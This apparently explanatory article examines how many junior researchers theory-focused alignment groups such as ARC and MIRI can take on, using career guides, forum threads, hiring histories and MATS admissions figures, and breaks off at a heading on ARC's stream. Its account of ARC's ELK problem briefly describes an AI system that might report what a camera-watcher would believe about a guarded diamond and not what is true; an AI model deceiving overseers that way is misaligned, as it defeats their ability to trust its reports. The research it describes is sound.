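# How many junior researchers theory-focused alignment groups such as ARC and MIRI can take on

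## The claim and the reasons given for it

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of it consists of experiments on existing AI models, while a smaller part relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual argument. Career advisers in the field often warn newcomers that this theoretical part has hardly any room for them, because the groups that do it hire a handful of people and have too few senior researchers to teach more. They advise newcomers to aim instead for experimental work, which has more jobs and training places.

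The usual examples are two nonprofits in Berkeley, California. The older is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. Its best-known programme was agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. Typical problems were how much confidence a program should place in a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove, and how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. MIRI closed its theory team in 2024, so most of what people have written about getting into MIRI is out of date.

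Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and it has had a reputation for unusually theoretical work, as *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) notes. ARC's early agenda, summarised in its post *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, was to design training objectives that lead a model to report honestly what it internally believes, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The agenda has since shifted. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, back as executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a trained neural network behaves as it does, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and build a better training objective from those predictions.

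Both programmes are theory-heavy agendas, meaning that they advance mainly through mathematics and conceptual argument, with few or no experiments on AI models. An empirical agenda advances mainly through such experiments. The careers charity 80,000 Hours treats the difference as a spectrum in *AI safety technical research*. People at the empirical end write code, train models and test them for risks. People at the theoretical end reason about hypothetical future systems, prove theorems and look for properties that a safe algorithm should have. Agent foundations is at the far theoretical end. Its researchers study something that does not depend on any particular hardware or software, and according to the essay *Agent foundations*, they are still working out which mathematical objects describe it.

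The usual contrast to these two groups is MATS (originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors for about three months. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and some fellows receive an extension of six months or more. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort get $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Each mentor or organisation runs its own part of the cohort, called a stream, on its own agenda. ARC runs one, and MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes most of its projects as primarily theoretical. 80,000 Hours notes that MATS mentors mostly do empirical work, so ARC's stream is unusual.

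### Places, posts and people who need neither

No single text makes the full argument for both ARC and MIRI, so it has to be pieced together from career guides, forum posts and their comments. The closest is Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), which separates research leads, who can set a research direction and supervise others in it, from contributors, who carry out projects that others propose. He wrote that contributor roles in theory were "pretty rare" and that, as far as he knew, only ARC offered them. He named ARC and MIRI among the few places doing conceptual research, which he called "particularly mentorship constrained", and was unsure whether MIRI was hiring. He repeatedly warned that he knew little about theoretical work, and he still thought everyone interested should apply to ARC.

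80,000 Hours later described much the same situation, with ARC as the main nonprofit offering contributor roles in theoretical research. This is weak corroboration, because its article drew on Rogers-Smith's. The article adds that most such roles are probably in universities, for PhD students whose supervisors work on relevant problems, so a count limited to ARC and MIRI leaves those students out.

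The argument depends heavily on theory groups lacking a role for contributors who have no research ideas yet. An empirical team can use a good programmer at that stage because someone else picks the experiment, and the result shows fairly soon whether the programmer ran it well. Theory gives much poorer feedback, so Rogers-Smith says theorists need strong judgement to avoid getting lost in work that does not help with alignment. Beginners have not had time to develop that judgement and must rely on a mentor's.

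A group's absorptive capacity is the number of new people it can take on in a given time and make productive. People who argue about this number are often counting different things: short mentoring places, permanent posts, or researchers who can do useful work without a mentor.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a group has five mentors, each takes one or two juniors at a time, and the group runs two rounds a year. It then has between 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 mentoring places a year. If one junior in five stays, the group makes two to four permanent hires, and 8 to 16 juniors leave without a post. If a quarter of those can continue to do useful work independently, on grants or in a university, the field gains another two to four researchers. At the upper end, the group could reasonably be said to absorb 20 newcomers a year (all mentoring places), four (permanent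 hires only) or eight (permanent hires plus independent researchers).

The number of places for juniors and the number of hires can also change independently. A funder trying to increase the number and quality of people in the field could pay for each mentor to take twice as many juniors. That would double the places, but hires might not rise at all, because they also depend on the group's budget and its hiring bar, the ability or track record it requires for a post. Recruitment at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows the difference between a place and a post. ARC takes on visiting researchers all year round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team joined that way. It also considers people directly for permanent posts, but sets a considerably higher bar for them.

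Finding a problem that a newcomer can make progress on in ten weeks, and then judging whether the answer is any good, presumably takes mentors more effort than meetings do. In ARC's MATS stream, according to MATS, each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Two fellows would take up perhaps six hours of the mentor's week, so meeting time does not seem to be what limits the number of places.

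### What stands in a newcomer's way

Chris Leong, who was trying to enter the field himself, gave the fullest list of obstacles in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (2022). MIRI no longer seemed to run internships or its workshops for computer scientists, although one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, ran internships separately. MIRI also published much less than before because it was concerned that some findings could do harm if they spread. Leong supported that decision, but it gave outsiders less research to build on.

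Machine learning had good study materials for much of what a safety researcher needs, and a recognised route through a master's degree and a PhD, with scholarships along the way, but agent foundations had no such route. It also had no equivalent of peer review, which gives researchers expert criticism and shows readers that competent people have checked the work. Forum posts receive upvotes instead, but these partly measure how popular or readable a post is and have no value outside the field.

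People who train for theoretical work also lose more if they fail to enter the field. Someone who trains for machine learning safety and does not get in can take a well-paid job in industry, either as an alternative career or while building up relevant experience. Few other employers need knowledge of agent foundations, and a newcomer may need savings to acquire it.

Leong attributed other difficulties to the field's small size. General AI safety courses and support programmes concentrate on machine learning and may be unable to judge theoretical work. Collaborators are also scarce. A commenter recalled a discussion session at an effective altruism conference where nearly all of the about twelve tables were full, but the agent foundations table had two people.

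Only some of the reasons on this list concern capacity. Too few mentors, no internships and nobody able to vet applicants limit how many people a group can take on. The lack of a fallback career or of scholarships limits how many people apply. The two problems look alike from outside because both lead to few hires, but the first calls for more mentors and the second for money or study materials. Money was not short at the time. Leong noted that MIRI had skipped its fundraiser that year because it was so well funded.

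Some newcomers also leave theory after they have started. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, imagines two graduates who each enter a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, and correctly sees that she has no traction on it. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Wentworth argues that selection favours whoever works on the easier problem, whether or not it is the right one, so newcomers drift away from hard theory. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* gives a similar reason, that the hardest problems are difficult to make legible to other people and so attract fewer mentors and collaborators. If that is right, a theory group could fill all its mentoring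 places and still produce few theorists.

Whether this matters depends on how many theorists the field needs. Leong thought foundations work should be a niche and was undecided about its importance. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, expects empirical work to make up the vast majority of the person-hours needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. She is sceptical of most theoretical alignment research but makes an exception for ARC's, and she discloses that ARC's founder is her husband. If she is right, a small intake into theory is roughly what the field needs, except possibly at ARC.

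### Can anyone teach it?

In the longest reply to Leong's post, the commenter, apparently Wentworth, accepts nearly every item on the list but disagrees about the cause. Leong described faults in the path into the field, which the commenter attributes to the work itself. The work is preparadigmatic, meaning the field has no agreed problems, methods or standards for judging results. The commenter argues that nobody knows which concepts to apply or which skills to train, and that if researchers just picked some, they would probably pick wrongly.

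Most of Leong's obstacles follow from this. There is no standard course or PhD in the subject because nobody knows what it should teach. The credibility gained from a reviewed paper would be largely fake, because most people doing MIRI-style research think most of the others are going about it wrong. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, but according to the reply, these had produced few new theorists.

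A company with unusual software tools can hire a capable programmer and teach the tools, because it knows what they are, but a recruit to preparadigmatic research has to learn to build a paradigm. The reply's author knew of nobody who had taught that at scale, but was trying to. The author also argues that a smoother path would select the wrong people, since working out one's own methods is a central part of the job. Wentworth, writing under his own name in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, similarly advises newcomers to expect to chart their own course and set their own agenda. He counts this as an attraction for the people he has in mind.

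If the argument is sound, adding mentors would create more places but not many more theorists. The people best suited to the work would also be the ones who depend least on getting a place.

A commenter in the same thread objects that some of these obstacles select for having savings or living near San Francisco, which have little to do with the ability to form new concepts. The commenter adds that philosophy also lacks agreed frameworks but still has students, who read a wide range of positions in the hope that something will inspire them, even if every position is wrong. The person who wrote the long reply did not really dispute this. They wrote that they had meant to show only that copying the training routes of settled sciences will fail, not that teaching is hopeless. This is a much weaker claim than saying the intake must stay small.

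Another commenter, a supporter of agent foundations, thought MIRI had looked for people in too narrow a circle. Academics already work on causal inference, decision theory, computational complexity and idealised models of induction, all close to MIRI's interests, and the commenter proposed sabbaticals for established scholars and scholarships for young ones. The commenter had also suggested a PhD-style apprenticeship to people at MIRI, who showed little interest. The commenter guessed that the reasons included a preference for a proven elite, the time that teaching takes, and a lack of organisational energy. Nobody from MIRI confirmed these guesses in the thread, but if they are even partly right, MIRI's small intake was to some extent a choice.

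The backgrounds of ARC's staff give this objection some support. According to MATS, Victor Lecomte came to ARC from research in computational complexity and Mike Winer from statistical physics. Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory. MATS's page on the ARC stream says ARC wants fellows with mathematical maturity and the background of a strong undergraduate in mathematics, so ARC has some idea which skills it needs. Christiano also describes ARC's current plan as a specific bet that could fail visibly within 6 to 12 months, and people don't usually talk about preparadigmatic work that way. The argument from preparadigmatic research therefore fits MIRI's agent foundations much better than it fits ARC in 2026, and advisers are wrong to apply it equally to both groups.

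### Researchers who do not "stack"

Nate Soares, a long-time leader of MIRI, has a different reason for expecting little from extra recruits. He argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He says each new person with enough vision to lead sets off in a new direction. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes do not speed each other up, and Wentworth's arrival did little for either. Leaders occasionally find one or two people who see the problem the same way, and Soares guesses that good support of all kinds might double a leader's pace. He had tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and had failed.

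He argues that the space of possible approaches is enormous and that few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them through it. Each new person who does will probably go in a different direction. He offers a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. In this model, adding leaders would not produce the first solution any sooner, but support that doubled the pace of research would produce it in 15 years.

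Soares concedes that real paths differ in length, so adding people shortens the wait at least a little. The model also assumes that every path leads to a solution. If some paths may fail, extra people can be well worth having even when their efforts do not stack. For example, if each approach has a 10 per cent chance of working (another invented number), independently of the others, one leader has a 10 per cent chance of finding a solution, while ten leaders pursuing different approaches have about a 65 per cent chance between them, even if none of them works any faster.

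The argument implies a limit on how many people can usefully join one leader, but not on how many leaders the field can hold, and a newcomer who works independently doesn't take up a mentoring place. It also rests on Soares's experience with a small number of people, nearly all of them founders of their own programmes. ARC is now trying something closer to the opposite, with several researchers working on and supervising a single agenda, and Christiano expects the organisation to grow quickly. He is betting that at least one theoretical programme has reached the point where more people speed it up.

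## The hiring records of MIRI and ARC

MIRI's updates since 2018 and ARC's job adverts since 2022 record how many researchers each group had, how many more it wanted and how it chose them. MIRI's research team nearly doubled in two years before the organisation gave up most of its research, while ARC has stayed small.

### MIRI's expansion, 2018–2019

At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten research staff over the next two years. MIRI (2018) reported a gain of two by late November 2018 but still thought ten was possible. A year later, MIRI (2019) reported a gain of eight and expected a ninth recruit in February 2020, which would bring the research team from about 11 to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI planned to add roughly ten more by the end of 2021. Its annual spending, mostly on salaries, rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019.

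One of the two main kinds of event through which people reached MIRI was a summer fellows programme for mathematicians, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. In a summer update, MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before, so the share accepted fell from 40 per cent to under 18. Six interns also spent ten weeks at MIRI that summer, working mostly on tiling agents, the problem of how an AI system could justifiably trust a successor it builds.

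MIRI typically drew its hires and job trials from AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of all-expenses-paid workshops for programmers that each lasted four and a half days. It ran eight of these in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Buck Shlegeris, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, admitted only people he judged to be probably above its technical hiring bar.

Most of the recruits whom MIRI named in its 2018 and 2019 updates were engineers. Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, the two hires announced in summer 2018, had both worked as software engineers. Edward Kmett, a prolific programmer in the language Haskell, joined that November, and Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, followed in 2019. The other three are harder to classify:

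- Evan Hubinger had been a software engineer but came to do largely theoretical research on AI alignment.
- Rafe Kennedy had a degree in physics and philosophy and had worked at a data science start-up.
- Seraphina Nix, the February 2020 recruit, was a mathematics graduate with some research experience in machine learning.

Four of the seven named recruits were clearly engineers. At least two more people joined in the same period, so the exact split is uncertain, but MIRI did not present any of the seven as a hire for agent foundations. In late 2018 it was still recruiting for that team, "though at a much slower pace". It usually hired theorists it already knew from online forums, local discussion groups, visits and the summer programme.

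The expansion is therefore weak evidence of how many theorists MIRI could take on. The number of places on the summer programme can also differ greatly from the number of posts at MIRI. In 2018, 30 fellows attended, and the two researchers MIRI announced that summer were both engineers.

### MIRI stops hiring theorists

In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI quoted this in its strategy update of early 2024. MIRI had nearly doubled its research staff for a programme that its leaders largely gave up about a year later. The recruits may have been excellent and the ideas wrong, but a group's capacity to take on researchers includes only those it makes productive, so a team of 20 is weak evidence that MIRI could make good use of 20 people.

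MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. Over the next two years the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

Kidd (2023) gives a contrasting account of this period in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, writing that MIRI immediately hired five people after someone he called Vivek joined, despite a long hiring freeze. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, used the story to argue that a shortage of research leads holds the field back. If the story is right, one new lead made room for five researchers. However, it is weak evidence, because Kidd gave it a single line in a list of discussion points, and MIRI's own summary of 2021 and 2022 mentions no such team, only "some exploration of other research ideas".

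In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was moving far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. It closed its agent foundations team in June 2024. At the end of that year MIRI (2024) planned to hire a few more communications specialists and technical governance researchers, who study how governments could regulate or halt AI development. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so a lack of money was not the reason it dropped theory.

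### ARC's growth from two researchers to five

When ARC advertised for staff in early 2022, it had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted to hire one or two more. Applicants had a two-hour remote interview and then a day at the office, with a longer trial where possible. Full-time salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 a year. ARC also invited students and people considering a career change to apply for internships at $15,000 a month.

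In January and February 2022, ARC ran a prize contest on its main problem at the time, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people see the vault only through a camera that a thief could tamper with. Contestants had to propose a way to train the system to say whether the diamond was really there. ARC then looked for a counterexample, typically a case where the same training would reward a system for saying what someone watching the footage would believe.

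ARC received 197 proposals in its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The contest was open to beginners. ARC encouraged questions "no matter how 'dumb'" in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, and one winner mentioned there that they had been on the forum for only about a month.

The contest also served as a search for recruits. ARC's job advert from the same months listed ideas for solving the problem, or counterexamples to other people's ideas, as signs of a good applicant, "even if they don't work". ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton with a $10,000 prize of his own and a share of another $5,000. By mid-2023 he was one of ARC's three permanent researchers. The other two were not among the winners named in that round, and Hilton was not a beginner, as he had already done research at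 OpenAI.

In its 2023 hiring round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a half-hour call and a day on site. It had recently hosted between zero and three temporary researchers at a time. Visiting researchers stayed for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to join full-time. Applicants without an easily assessed research record would probably have to visit first. In January 2024, ARC paused hiring and stopped processing expressions of interest. It expected to reopen in the second half of the year and gave no reason for the pause.

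By September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. That is a net gain of three in about four years and eight months, or 0.6 researchers a year.

The net figure understates how many people ARC took on, because each departure cancels an arrival. Xu is no longer on the list. David Matolcsi, whom ARC describes as a former researcher, and Eric Neyman, who first came as an intern in 2022 and later worked there, are not on it either. Including Matolcsi, Neyman and the four newer people on the list, at least six researchers joined after early 2022, or about 1.3 a year, roughly double the net rate.

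Even the higher figure leaves out visitors who did not stay. ARC does not publish a yearly count of them, but they could easily outnumber the hires. A single visiting post filled all year in ten-week turns would bring in five people. On its blog, ARC credits one piece of work to six people, including staff, visitors and outside collaborators. Most of them do not appear as permanent researchers in the lists from 2022, 2023 or 2026.

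Christiano planned rapid growth when he returned in 2026. He advertised first for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of research, and expected to open a hiring round for researchers within months. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly seeks visiting researchers through its hiring page. It also accepts expressions of interest from engineers who would use AI to automate its research, but has no concrete timetable for hiring them. If the automation works, some of ARC's growth could come from AI systems doing work that might otherwise have gone to junior staff.

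### Strategy, standards and supervision

A change of strategy explains most of MIRI's hiring record after 2020. MIRI was not trying to hire theorists in those years, so its lack of growth in theory is not evidence of how many it could have trained. The change does not explain MIRI's earlier hiring or any of ARC's.

Both groups had high standards. In his *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) asked for programmers at "high-end Google" level, although he did not require a PhD, machine learning experience or previous research. ARC also considered people without a research record, but gave them a three-hour puzzle test before meeting them. It expected about half of its visitors to be good enough to keep, so most of the rejections must have come before the visit.

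A high hiring bar explains why most applicants fail, but it doesn't explain as well why the same organisation hires many people in one period and few in another. MIRI's standard for engineers was demanding, yet its research staff grew by eight in two years once it had work for engineers and more money to pay them.

ARC's record fits a shortage of research leads fairly well. In 2023 each researcher worked mostly alone and checked in with an adviser perhaps twice a week. ARC had three permanent researchers and at most three temporary ones. By 2026 all five full-time researchers were offering to mentor MATS fellows. Kidd also says that Redwood Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, shrank partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. He thinks alignment organisations should stay small in any case, since a group that outgrows its managers loses focus. On that view, ARC's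 small size is healthy, and the field needs more groups like it.

MIRI had a different problem with supervision. In 2019 it had a flat management structure, and its mathematical researchers each worked from their own understanding of the problem, which colleagues weren't expected to share. This suits people who already have a research direction, but a junior researcher without one would have struggled to find part of a colleague's project to take on, regardless of how many senior researchers MIRI had.

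MIRI's reluctance to publish also made recruitment harder. In 2018, Soares expected it to make new researchers harder to attract and evaluate, because there would be fewer chances to try working together. The workshops were partly meant to make up for that.

### Problems that a newcomer can be given

The remaining explanation is that theory groups often cannot state their problems clearly enough to hand them to someone new. In 2018, MIRI was recruiting for two kinds of work that differed in this respect. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. Agent foundations had required recruits whose research taste was extremely close to the existing team's. The newer work, building software to test ideas about alignment, seemed to "give out its own guideposts". A programmer could at least see whether the code passed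 its automatic checks or whether a proof went through. MIRI relaxed its requirement on taste somewhat and hired mostly engineers.

Good engineers far outnumber mathematicians interested in agent foundations, which weakens the comparison. MIRI would probably have hired more engineers even if both kinds of work had been equally easy to explain. Its later disappointment also shows that a problem can be clear enough to hand over and still produce no useful results.

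ARC's job adverts are a better test because its work stayed theoretical throughout. In early 2022 it was looking for people who would enjoy inventing algorithms and then finding ways to break them. ARC said it could rule out almost every proposal without an experiment, by thinking of a plausible situation in which the algorithm would fail, so it did nearly all the work with pen and paper. A newcomer could start immediately but would have had trouble telling good work from bad, because they would have needed ARC's judgement on whether a situation was plausible and whether a repair avoided the difficulty or merely hid it.

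By mid-2023 ARC was running into "concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science". It now had more need of people with a strong theoretical background and was keen to hire them whether or not they had worked on alignment. Some problems were purely mathematical, such as a set on matrix completion (filling in missing entries in a grid of numbers), although ARC warned that these were unusually well defined. Much of the research still fell between formal problems and informal questions, and staff would break it into smaller pieces.

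Mike Winer's 2026 account for ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes "a host of concrete technical problems". Many of them come from a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Sampling estimates a neural network's average output over random inputs by running the network on many inputs and taking the mean, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many runs. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some method that analyses the network's internal workings can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, on average over networks with random weights. ARC already has a method that beats sampling for one simple type, the multilayer perceptron.

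This gives a newcomer the well-defined job of taking a type of network that nobody has tried, devising an estimation method for it, and comparing the method's error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of compute. Winer calls the work "extremely parallelizable" and suggests giving different cases to academics who already know them. One could extend the results to transformers (the design behind modern language models), and another could work on a system from condensed matter physics. The newcomer still needs some judgement, because a method counts only if it is "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes unseen behaviour will resemble behaviour already seen. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word.

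*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* shows the effect on a newcomer. Its author, a physicist, had known only ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge and had struggled to imagine concrete experiments on it. Winer, whom the author had met at a physics workshop, invited the author to visit in late 2025. ARC provided small projects suited to a background in statistical physics, and the author found the problems "astonishingly concrete". Two weeks was long enough to start on them, but too short to show whether the work would be useful to ARC.

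ARC's contests changed as well. In 2022 its staff had to assess 197 written proposals and explain what was wrong with them. Its newer contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, asks people to improve ARC's estimation algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons. A computer can presumably score these entries, so many more people could take part without taking much of ARC's time.

Large parts of ARC's agenda are still hard to delegate. Winer says the work on real data, as opposed to simple random inputs, currently requires too much background, although he thinks ARC could separate out parts for academics with some effort. Nobody has stated a precise conjecture for another strand, detecting when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. Deciding what a system should be aligned to requires a good grasp of both ARC's methods and the wider field, which few people have. Accordingly, ARC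 says in its advert for fellows, published by MATS, that it prefers people who can do productive research without formal problem statements.

ARC's permanent staff has grown little so far, even though its research problems have become clearer. ARC was already describing concrete problems in mid-2023, but it paused hiring within months and had only two more full-time researchers in September 2026 than in mid-2023. The biggest change may be too recent to show in those numbers, since Neyman dates ARC's fastest progress to 2025 and attributes most of it to a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling. So far the change has mainly widened the range of people who can contribute, including physicists on short visits, academics in other fields and contest entrants, few of whom appear on a staff list. If ARC still has about five researchers in late 2027, despite having problems it can hand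 over and a director who wants to expand, supervision or the hiring bar would be the more likely limit on its growth.

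## What employers and mentoring programmes report

A shortage of supervisors could be specific to theory or common to the whole field. MATS has interviewed employers about their needs twice, and its admissions figures allow a rough comparison between newcomers interested in theory and those interested in experiments.

### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each. It wanted to test the common view that the field's main constraint is a lack of research leaders, and concluded that this was only partly true. The shortage was worst at medium-sized organisations, but even they often needed good managers more than people with new ideas.

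MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new research directions, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing direction, and Amplifiers manage people and projects and communicate the work. Most organisations wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments for them, and small nonprofits wanted them too. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first. Few wanted a Connector, because the founder of a small group was usually one already.

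In the comments, a co-author of the study added that each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it weren't short of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. Many interviewees had wanted something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The co-author also estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten Iterators. The figure of 100 is one person's extrapolation of how much work is waiting, not of how many people a group could take on now.

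These findings may not show that experimental work has room and theory does not, because a Connector is not the same thing as a theorist. MATS named Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger as examples of Connectors, and stressed that most Connectors can also design and run experiments. A junior at ARC who works out an estimation method for one more type of neural network is arguably closer to an Iterator, but one who uses proofs instead of experiments. MATS did say separately that it saw few opportunities in theoretical research detached from current AI systems. It attributed this to jobs and funding being concentrated elsewhere, not to theorists lacking time to teach.

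Current employers are also poorly placed to judge how many founders are needed, because someone who would start a new agenda, and later hire for it, fills no existing vacancy. One commenter compared asking them to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS had deliberately said little about the need for new organisations.

### Empirical groups are short of supervisors too

MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman, who conducted all of them, describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and the main complaint was that too few senior people can supervise others.

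A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the supervision drops, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. They also need to avoid hiring mistakes, so they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Some larger organisations did have people free to supervise, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

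ARC recruits mostly through long visits and MIRI recruited through workshops and personal acquaintance, so both look fairly ordinary by this standard. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) likewise found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. Written applications are a poor substitute for knowing the candidate. In three cohorts, the information MATS could extract from them explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

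The difference between theory and empirical groups is therefore probably one of degree. Even if an empirical manager can handle five to ten people and a theory mentor only one or two, empirical groups still run out of managers. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio of junior researchers to mentors in theory groups.

MATS kept its interviewees anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether ARC took part or how many theorists were interviewed. Teichman concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, but MATS has an interest in that conclusion, and the same post asks for donations to MATS. The reported shortage of managers is easier to trust, because employers have little reason to invent it.

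### Why experiments are easier to divide

In summer 2026, MATS ran a joint stream for several empirical groups. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects in the opening session. Fellows had about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences, and the researcher who had pitched a project became its main mentor. This format only works if a researcher can explain a project in a short pitch and a newcomer can find out within days whether it is feasible.

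Another empirical mentor, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, planned to start with far more people than he could keep. About 32 applicants would spend five weeks in an online exploration phase, and about eight of them would go on to twelve weeks in person (Ha, 2025). Nanda has worked with around 60 MATS fellows in all.

Theory is harder to divide up this way. MATS warns applicants to its theory track that finding the right way to formalise a problem is part of the work, and it expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends. In its empirical track, MATS gives education and seniority less weight than elsewhere, and mentors design projects to end in a paper, a tool or a set of tests. Even a failed experiment leaves data for the rest of the team to examine. Theory fellows also have to produce something, but it may be a conceptual essay, which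 a mentor has to think hard about to judge.

Empirical mentors may find it hard to spot who will do well. In three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because few low scorers were admitted, which leaves little variation to study. Still, programming speed does not seem to be what makes a junior useful, even in experimental work.

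### AI and the demand for juniors

Employers expect AI to take over much of the work that lets empirical groups take on more juniors. Teams at some of the leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that AI agents now build entire software features. Senior engineers get more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and someone has to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and a majority of technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

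*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, opens with a more encouraging point from the host, who says coding agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Both points can be true, because if agents let more people run experiments, knowing which ones to run becomes more valuable and being able to run them becomes less so.

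Beginners in theory do not gain much from this. Employers expect to want Connectors with good ideas and sound judgement, and in 2024 MATS already suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. The theoretical problems easiest to give to a junior are probably also the easiest to give to an AI system, and ARC already plans to automate part of its research.

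These are forecasts by people who were busy hiring, and MATS has not formally checked how its 2024 findings held up. A commenter who asked about this worried that newcomers might train as Connectors and then find that the jobs never appeared. The reply was that the three types still seemed sound but the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones with exceptional research judgement.

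### Places at MATS

MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the dates of the latest cohort, 28 September to 4 December, but not its size. The latest cohort with published numbers is the summer one, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the previous summer's cohort at 98 fellows and 57 mentors, so the number of mentors rose by three quarters while the number of fellows rose by less than a quarter. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part. Plenty of researchers are evidently willing to supervise a fellow for three months, so employers are presumably short of people who can supervise staff year after year.

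Getting in is difficult on any track. MATS says it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, down from a third in summer 2022. Anyone who advises newcomers to choose experiments because programmes like MATS can absorb many people should also mention the low acceptance rate.

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists about 62 separate streams for winter 2027, with 37 in the empirical track and only six in the theory track. Four of those six are also in the empirical track, which leaves only ARC's stream and that of Richard Ngo, who wants a theory of intelligence that covers many interacting agents. Ngo sets no required qualifications but expects to spend about two days a week with his fellows in person, so a theory stream without entry requirements can still take a lot of a mentor's time.

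The small share does not necessarily mean that few theorists can mentor, because MATS chooses its mentors and the mix of streams partly reflects what a group of advisers considers valuable. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that he had modelled the selection committee on the experts whom MATS's main funder consulted. He denied that funding dictated the choice, and said MATS had made these decisions without consulting the funder for at least two and a half years.

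According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 received offers, or 5.7 per cent. Applicants could choose more than one track, so many people appear in both columns below.

| Stage | Ticked Empirical | Ticked Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 | 75 |
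| Received an offer | 107 | 36 |
| Offers as a share of applicants | 6.4% | 5.2% |

The chances of an offer were nearly the same. The 36 offers are an upper limit for theory, because people who ticked both tracks may have ended up in an empirical stream. Only 19 of the 126 people with offers had not ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 had ticked both.

The two groups differ more at the last step. Mentors ranked about a third of the theory applicants they reviewed and under a quarter of the empirical ones, but 52 per cent of the ranked theory applicants then went onto the waiting list, compared with 27 per cent of the ranked empirical applicants. This hints that the theory applicants were good enough but places ran out, although one mentor with a very long list could produce the same pattern.

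### ARC's stream

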